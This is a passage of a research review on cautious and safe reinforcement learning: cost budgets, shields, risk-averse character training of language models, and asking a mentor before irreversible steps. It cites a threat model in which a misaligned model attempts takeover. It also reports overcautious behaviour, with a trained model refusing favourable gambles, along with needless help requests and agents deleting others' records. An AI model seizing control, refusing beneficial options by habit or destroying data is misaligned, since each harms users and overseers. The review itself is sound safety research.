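But the limit applies only to the average cost, which is a serious weakness when harm is irreversible. If ruin has a cost of 1,000 and the budget is 10, a policy with a 1 per cent chance of ruin per episode stays within the budget, although most agents that follow it will be ruined within 100 episodes. To prevent this, a designer has to set the cost of ruin much higher or the budget much lower.

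Moeini and colleagues' method, SCARED, turns the limit into a penalty. Training maximises the policy's total reward minus λ times the total amount by which individual episodes exceed the budget. An episode that stays well under the budget earns no bonus and doesn't offset one that goes over. The weight λ rises when any episode goes over the budget and falls when every episode stays under it. The researchers proved that training can settle only on policies that keep to the budget and earn as much reward as it allows. The proof assumes that such a policy exists and that training finds the best policy at each step, so it doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in a new task.

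The agent also sees how much of its budget remains, so a user can make the same network bolder or more cautious by changing one number. The researchers tested this in five simulated environments. One was the grid with hidden obstacles from their earlier experiment. In two others, a robot had to find a hidden goal among hidden hazards, and in the last two, a running robot (HalfCheetah or Ant) had to stay below a hidden speed limit. Agents with larger budgets earned more reward, and even the episodes that used the most budget nearly always stayed within it. Agents trained with the comparison methods didn't adjust consistently to the budget.

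SCARED needs an environment that reports costs and a user who can choose a sensible budget. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't remove the risk from hazards nobody modeled. For example, an agent incurs no cost for deleting a stranger's records unless somebody has defined one.

### Checking each action against the budget

SCARED relies on the trained network to respond properly to its budget. Kwon and colleagues added a separate check called a shield, which adjusts the network's choices before the agent acts. Several small networks predict the total future cost of each candidate action, and the shield uses the highest prediction. If that prediction exceeds the remaining budget by x, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e^(−x). Suppose the agent has 3 units left and is equally likely to take a path with a predicted cost of 2 or one with a predicted cost of 5. The shield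 leaves the first path's weight unchanged and multiplies the second's by about 0.14, which lowers the second path's probability from 50 to about 12 per cent.

The table compares SCARED with and without the shield in three of the five environments.

| Environment | Average reward per episode | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with hidden obstacles | 0.62 → 0.90 | 1.66 → 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 → 324.4 | 1.34 → 0.34 |
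| HalfCheetah | 252.8 → 154.3 | 1.84 → 0.35 |

In the grid and in Ant, the shield improved both reward and safety. In HalfCheetah, it cut the cost by 81 per cent but also cut the reward by 39 per cent. The shield's internal model was least accurate in this environment, which may have made it too pessimistic.

In the two navigation tasks, agents with the shield had higher costs at first than agents without it, but lower costs from the second episode in one task and the third in the other. This later improvement would be of little use if an agent could not recover from a failure in the first episode.

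Kwon and colleagues also proved that an agent's safety margin, which is the remaining budget minus the predicted cost, shrinks in one step by no more than the errors in the shield's predictions. But those errors may be large in an unfamiliar task, and the shield only makes over-budget actions less likely, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent is safe.

### Learning from a careful teacher

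Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, revisited the idea of imitating another agent's learning history. Earlier versions imitated agents that learned under one fixed cost limit, so the histories contained no examples of how to behave when the budget was small from the start. The researchers instead programmed a teacher that explores more when it has more budget left. Once the teacher has found the goal or the speed limit, it switches to an expert policy that fits the remaining budget.

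In the grid, agents that imitated histories with varied budgets earned 0.167 more reward in their final episodes than agents that imitated histories with a single budget, and their average cost was about 0.8 lower. In the other environments, their costs were higher in some cases and lower in others.

The researchers then added a correction called A-Lag, which makes an action less likely if its predicted immediate cost is high. The correction starts at zero in each new task, grows after an episode that exceeds the budget and shrinks after one that doesn't. Compared with imitation alone, A-Lag had a lower average cost in all five environments, but its final reward was 18 per cent lower in Ant and 5 to 7 per cent lower in three others.

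Average cost can hide how often an agent breaks its limit and how badly, as the two running robots show.

| Robot and method | Final reward | Episodes over budget | Average excess in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, imitation alone | 350.9 | 35.6% | about 6 |
| Ant, with A-Lag | 286.4 | 18.4% | about 12 |
| HalfCheetah, imitation alone | 206.7 | 12.3% | about 20 |
| HalfCheetah, with A-Lag | 218.5 | 15.8% | about 13 |

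In Ant, A-Lag halved the number of violations but doubled their average size. This could be more harmful overall if large violations are much worse than small ones.

A-Lag offers no extra protection in the first episode, because its correction starts at zero. It also predicts only the cost of the next step, so it can't steer an agent away from a step that is harmless in itself but leads into a trap. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare it with SCARED or the shield, because those methods learn by acting in the training environments while A-Lag learns from stored histories, so it's unclear which of the three is safest.

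### Caution from doubt about the reward

All of these methods need a cost signal, but an older line of work looked for ways an agent could learn caution from ordinary rewards. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on images of handwritten digits, with eleven possible actions. Ten actions each named a digit, and earned 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh, which the researchers describe as asking for help, always earned 0.25. After training, the agent saw pictures of clothes or letters instead. An ordinary network asked for help with fewer than 2 per cent of the clothes, because it nearly always predicted a higher reward for naming a digit.

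To make the agent more cautious, the researchers trained 2,000 networks on the same digits, each with different random starting weights. The networks predicted similar rewards for digits, and also for the help action because its reward never varied, but their predictions differed for calling a boot a seven. The researchers then repeatedly drew 20 of the networks at random and improved the policy against whichever one predicted the lowest reward for it.

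Suppose three networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for calling the boot a seven. An agent that goes by the average prediction calls it a seven, because 0.33 is more than the guaranteed 0.25, but one that goes by the lowest prediction takes the 0.25.

When the researchers computed a separate policy for each image, the most cautious agent asked for help with 89 per cent of the clothes and 68 per cent of the letters. Many of the letters it treated as digits, such as O and S, do look like digits. It asked for help needlessly with only 2 per cent of real digits. But when the researchers computed a single policy for all the clothes together, it asked for help with only 29 per cent of them, because the worst case then depended on the average over thousands of pictures.

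The agent also had to learn which option was safe. In a version with slightly noisy rewards, agents trained on 1 per cent of the digits showed no extra caution, because they had too little training data to learn that the help action was reliable.

In another test, the agent drove a simulated car on a grid. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, and hitting one reduced the agent's reward. When obstacles appeared on the road, agents that acted on the average prediction almost always drove at full speed. The cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of their networks had generalised from obstacles in the ditches to obstacles on the road, and planning for the worst case gave those networks more influence.

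Mohammedalamen and colleagues addressed only uncertainty about rewards. They assumed that the agent had an accurate model of what its actions would do, which a self-driving car lacks on its first snowy road. Their method also evaluated every policy exactly, so it worked only in small environments. A year later, Grau-Moya and colleagues' marble experiments used disagreement between networks, but their agent learned from experience whether to approach or avoid unfamiliar things. The shield uses the highest of several cost predictions, which is a simpler form of the same pessimism.

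### Careless training, careful use

An agent that trains where failure has no penalty should learn to take chances, as the worked example with free resets showed. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) presents CARL, a method for training in such environments without producing a reckless agent. In training, the agent learns what actions lead to instead of forming a habit of taking them. A separate planner then chooses actions in the new environment, and the designer can make it as cautious as they like.

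CARL trains a group of networks to predict what each action will do, using environments that differ in some hidden way, such as the width of a car. In a new environment, it simulates many possible outcomes for each plan. One version of the planner scores a plan by the average of its worst half of outcomes. The other uses the average of all outcomes and subtracts a penalty for the predicted chance of catastrophe. This second version needs training data with catastrophic states labelled. CARL retrains its prediction networks as the agent gains experience, so unlike SCARED, it changes weights during a task.

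In the driving test, the training cars were between 0.05 and 0.10 units wide. With a car 0.20 units wide, the version with the catastrophe penalty was the only method that turned a corner and reached its goal. It drove slowly and took the turn wide. On cars like those in training, it did slightly worse than planning without caution.

The version without labels was less dependable, which suggests that pessimism about reward is a poor substitute for knowing which states are dangerous. When controlling a running robot with a disabled leg joint, this version earned about 750 points, compared with nearly 1,200 for a planner with no caution and about 1,400 for the version with the penalty. When controlling a robotic hand that had to rotate two balls, it dropped them more often than the planner with no caution.

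Even the better version failed on nearly every attempt to balance poles much longer than any in training, and caution only delayed the fall. The agent could also start again after each catastrophe, so these tests measured how many times it failed before succeeding, not whether it could avoid a first failure.

Moeini and colleagues describe later methods that also retrain on each new task. One from 2021 learns a general danger detector from many environments, then adjusts it with a little data from the new environment. SCARED and its successors later replaced this retraining with reliance on the agent's context.

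### Instincts that learning can't change

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, the instinct network stays fixed while the policy learns. It proposes an action of its own and also sets a number s between 0 and 1 for each direction of movement. The agent then does

s × policy's action + (1 − s) × instinct's action

Near a forbidden zone, the policy might output a move of 0.08 units forward while the instinct outputs a move of 0.05 back. If s is 0.1, the agent moves about 0.04 back. Where there is no danger, the instinct can set s close to 1, which lets the policy explore freely.

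Simulated evolution shapes both networks. It scores each agent by how close the agent gets to its goal after a period of learning, and subtracts 10 points for every step in a forbidden zone, including steps taken while learning. The resulting protection is inborn, so the agent doesn't first need warnings such as the predator cues that made young coral reef fish wary.

The method assumes that the same states are hazardous in every task. This was true in the navigation test, where the goal moved but the four forbidden zones did not, and distance sensors could detect the zones. It is much less true of software, where deleting a database may be right if it is a test copy and disastrous if it is the original. An agent with a fixed instinct would have to tell the two apart from what it can observe, and learning during the task could not correct the instinct if it failed.

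The 2026 shield also places a fixed network between the policy and the world. But its predictions depend partly on the agent's history, so it can respond to hazards that move from one task to the next.

### Training language models to dislike risk

Developers can describe in words the attitude to risk they want a language model to have. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used this method to make models averse to risking their own money, computing power and other resources. The rationale comes from a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. A misaligned, risk-neutral model might attempt a takeover with a small chance of success because the prize is so large, whereas a risk-averse one might prefer a modest payment for cooperating.

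The researchers wanted a specific degree of risk aversion. They valued a change of x dollars at

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

With this formula, a coin flip for $100 is worth the same as a sure $38, so the agent should take a sure $40 instead. It should still prefer a 75 per cent chance of $600 to a sure $5. But extra money soon stops mattering, so a coin flip for any prize, even a trillion dollars, is worth no more than about $69.

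Training worked as follows:

1. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of 8 to 13 statements in the first person, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the formula.
2. One copy of the model, the teacher, had the constitution in its instructions. Another copy, the student, did not.
3. The student answered questions from a set of 960 about everyday decisions, for instance whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one.
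4. Training adjusted the student so that its answers became more like those the teacher would have given.

None of the questions used the main test's format, a menu of gambles with stated odds. The researchers tried 12 versions of the constitution on each of four open models. They also trained three controls per model, with constitutions that described a risk-neutral character, a risk-seeking one, and the keeper of a small-town mineral museum. The table shows how often each model chose the option the formula favours over a long shot at a larger sum.

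| Model | Before training | Best risk-averse version | Risk-neutral control | Risk-seeking control | Museum control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 40.1% | 28.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 18.7% | 17.2% | 21.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 3.7% | 22.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 10.7% | 3.0% | 19.3% |

The content of the constitution mattered, since training on the museum keeper control had much less effect on the Gemma models. Results from the best constitutions somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the weakest risk-averse constitution brought Gemma-4-31B to only 45 per cent. Constitutions that described what the model is like worked better than ones that gave it procedures to follow.

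### How far the attitude carried over

For the best version of Gemma-4-31B, caution about money extended to computing time, where its rate of favoured choices rose from 23 to 81 per cent. The rate hardly changed for decisions about a user's money and didn't change for decisions about saving lives. This was partly intended, because under the constitution the model was meant to apply its caution only to its own resources.

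The format of the question made a surprising difference. With the standard menus, the best version of Qwen3.8-27B made the favoured choice only 39 per cent of the time. That rose to 95 per cent in tests where the researchers hid similar choices inside a longer task, had the model act through a software tool, replaced the odds with words such as "likely", or let the model divide a budget freely. Someone who had used only the menus would have concluded that the training had mostly failed.

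Three comparison methods trained the models on menus of gambles. Kristina Zhang and others had tested these methods earlier in 2026. In the changed formats, the methods scored 46 to 57 per cent on the two Qwen models. On the Gemma models, the best of the three matched or beat character training.

Gemma-4-31B had the opposite problem to Qwen. When it could divide a budget freely, its best version never put anything into the gamble, although the formula always recommended at least 8 per cent. It also rejected every gamble in a set where the formula narrowly favoured accepting, whereas the untrained model had accepted them all. It usually gave these answers without any calculation. The statement that it was "not timid" was evidently not enough to prevent this.

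Training also made the models choose sooner rewards more often. In Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 33 per cent to between 68 and 78 per cent. Some of this increase may come from the training method itself, because the museum control also rose, to 53 per cent. In Gemma-4-31B, the rate rose from 7 per cent to between 12 and 52 per cent, while all three controls stayed below 7 per cent. This side effect is worrying because an agent that heavily discounts the future has less reason to avoid ruin. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed.

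Dhoot and colleagues tested choices between hypothetical payoffs, not whether a model would do damage to finish a task. A model that is cautious only about its own resources could still overwrite other people's records.

### Asking before an irreversible step

An agent that can ask for help doesn't have to learn which actions are deadly by trying them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it aims to maximise the product of these chances.

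Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor at a steady rate forever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But they also found that if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless, an algorithm exists that learns it safely. As the number of rounds grows, the gap between the agent's performance and the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks.

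The guarantee assumes that a mentor is always available and that the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. The number of questions it asks depends heavily on how similar its situations are. Suppose, as a simplified rule, that the agent asks whenever its situation differs by more than 0.1 from every situation it has already asked about. If each situation is described by one number between 0 and 1, the agent asks at most 10 questions, however long it runs. With six such numbers, and a difference of more than 0.1 in any of them enough to count, it may need to ask up to a million.

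Similarity can also mislead an agent. In the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, an agent that judged similarity by company names would have seen no reason to ask. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it offers no protection when the mentor approves a dangerous action.

The help action in the digit experiment was much simpler. It gave the agent a fixed reward but no answer to learn from, so the agent would have asked about the same boot again.

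### Weighing the costs

Whether avoiding harm justifies losing reward depends on how bad the harm is. In HalfCheetah, the shield gave up about 98 points of reward per episode to avoid 1.5 units of cost, or roughly 66 points for each unit. That trade is worthwhile if a unit of cost is an injury to a person, but not if it is a scratch on a robot. In the grid and in Ant, there was no trade-off because the shield also increased the reward.

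Timidity is easier to miss. Gemma-4-31B scored 90.5 per cent on the main test of risk aversion, but its refusal of good gambles showed up mainly in other tests. A developer who checks only whether an agent declines bad risks can't tell good judgment from a habit of always refusing. The hot stove effect also makes such a habit hard to unlearn.

Needless questions take up people's time, so developers have a commercial reason to discourage them, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The cautious agent asked for help on only 2 per cent of familiar digits, but even that rate would mean 20 interruptions in every 1,000 routine decisions.

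The methods that need the least advance knowledge of hazards have also been the least precise. SCARED, its successors, the instinct network and the better version of CARL all learn from costs, penalties or labels that somebody attached to known dangers. CARL's other version needed only ordinary rewards, but it sometimes did worse than having no caution. Character training needs only a written description, but it produced models that were too bold in one format and too timid in another. Asking for help avoids advance labels, but it requires somebody who can recognise the danger when the agent asks.

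Of these methods, only character training has a published test on large language models. Anthropic has also used stopping tasks on Claude models, but has not published a test that isolates their effect. The others have been limited to small networks in simulations, or to proofs. Training 2,000 copies of a frontier model to see where they disagree would be far too expensive, and risk-sensitive meta-training needs a simulator that can sample several futures from the same moment. Cost budgets look easier to transfer to language-model agents, which already keep a record of their actions and the results. But someone would first have to assign a cost to every command the agent might run, including ones nobody has anticipated.
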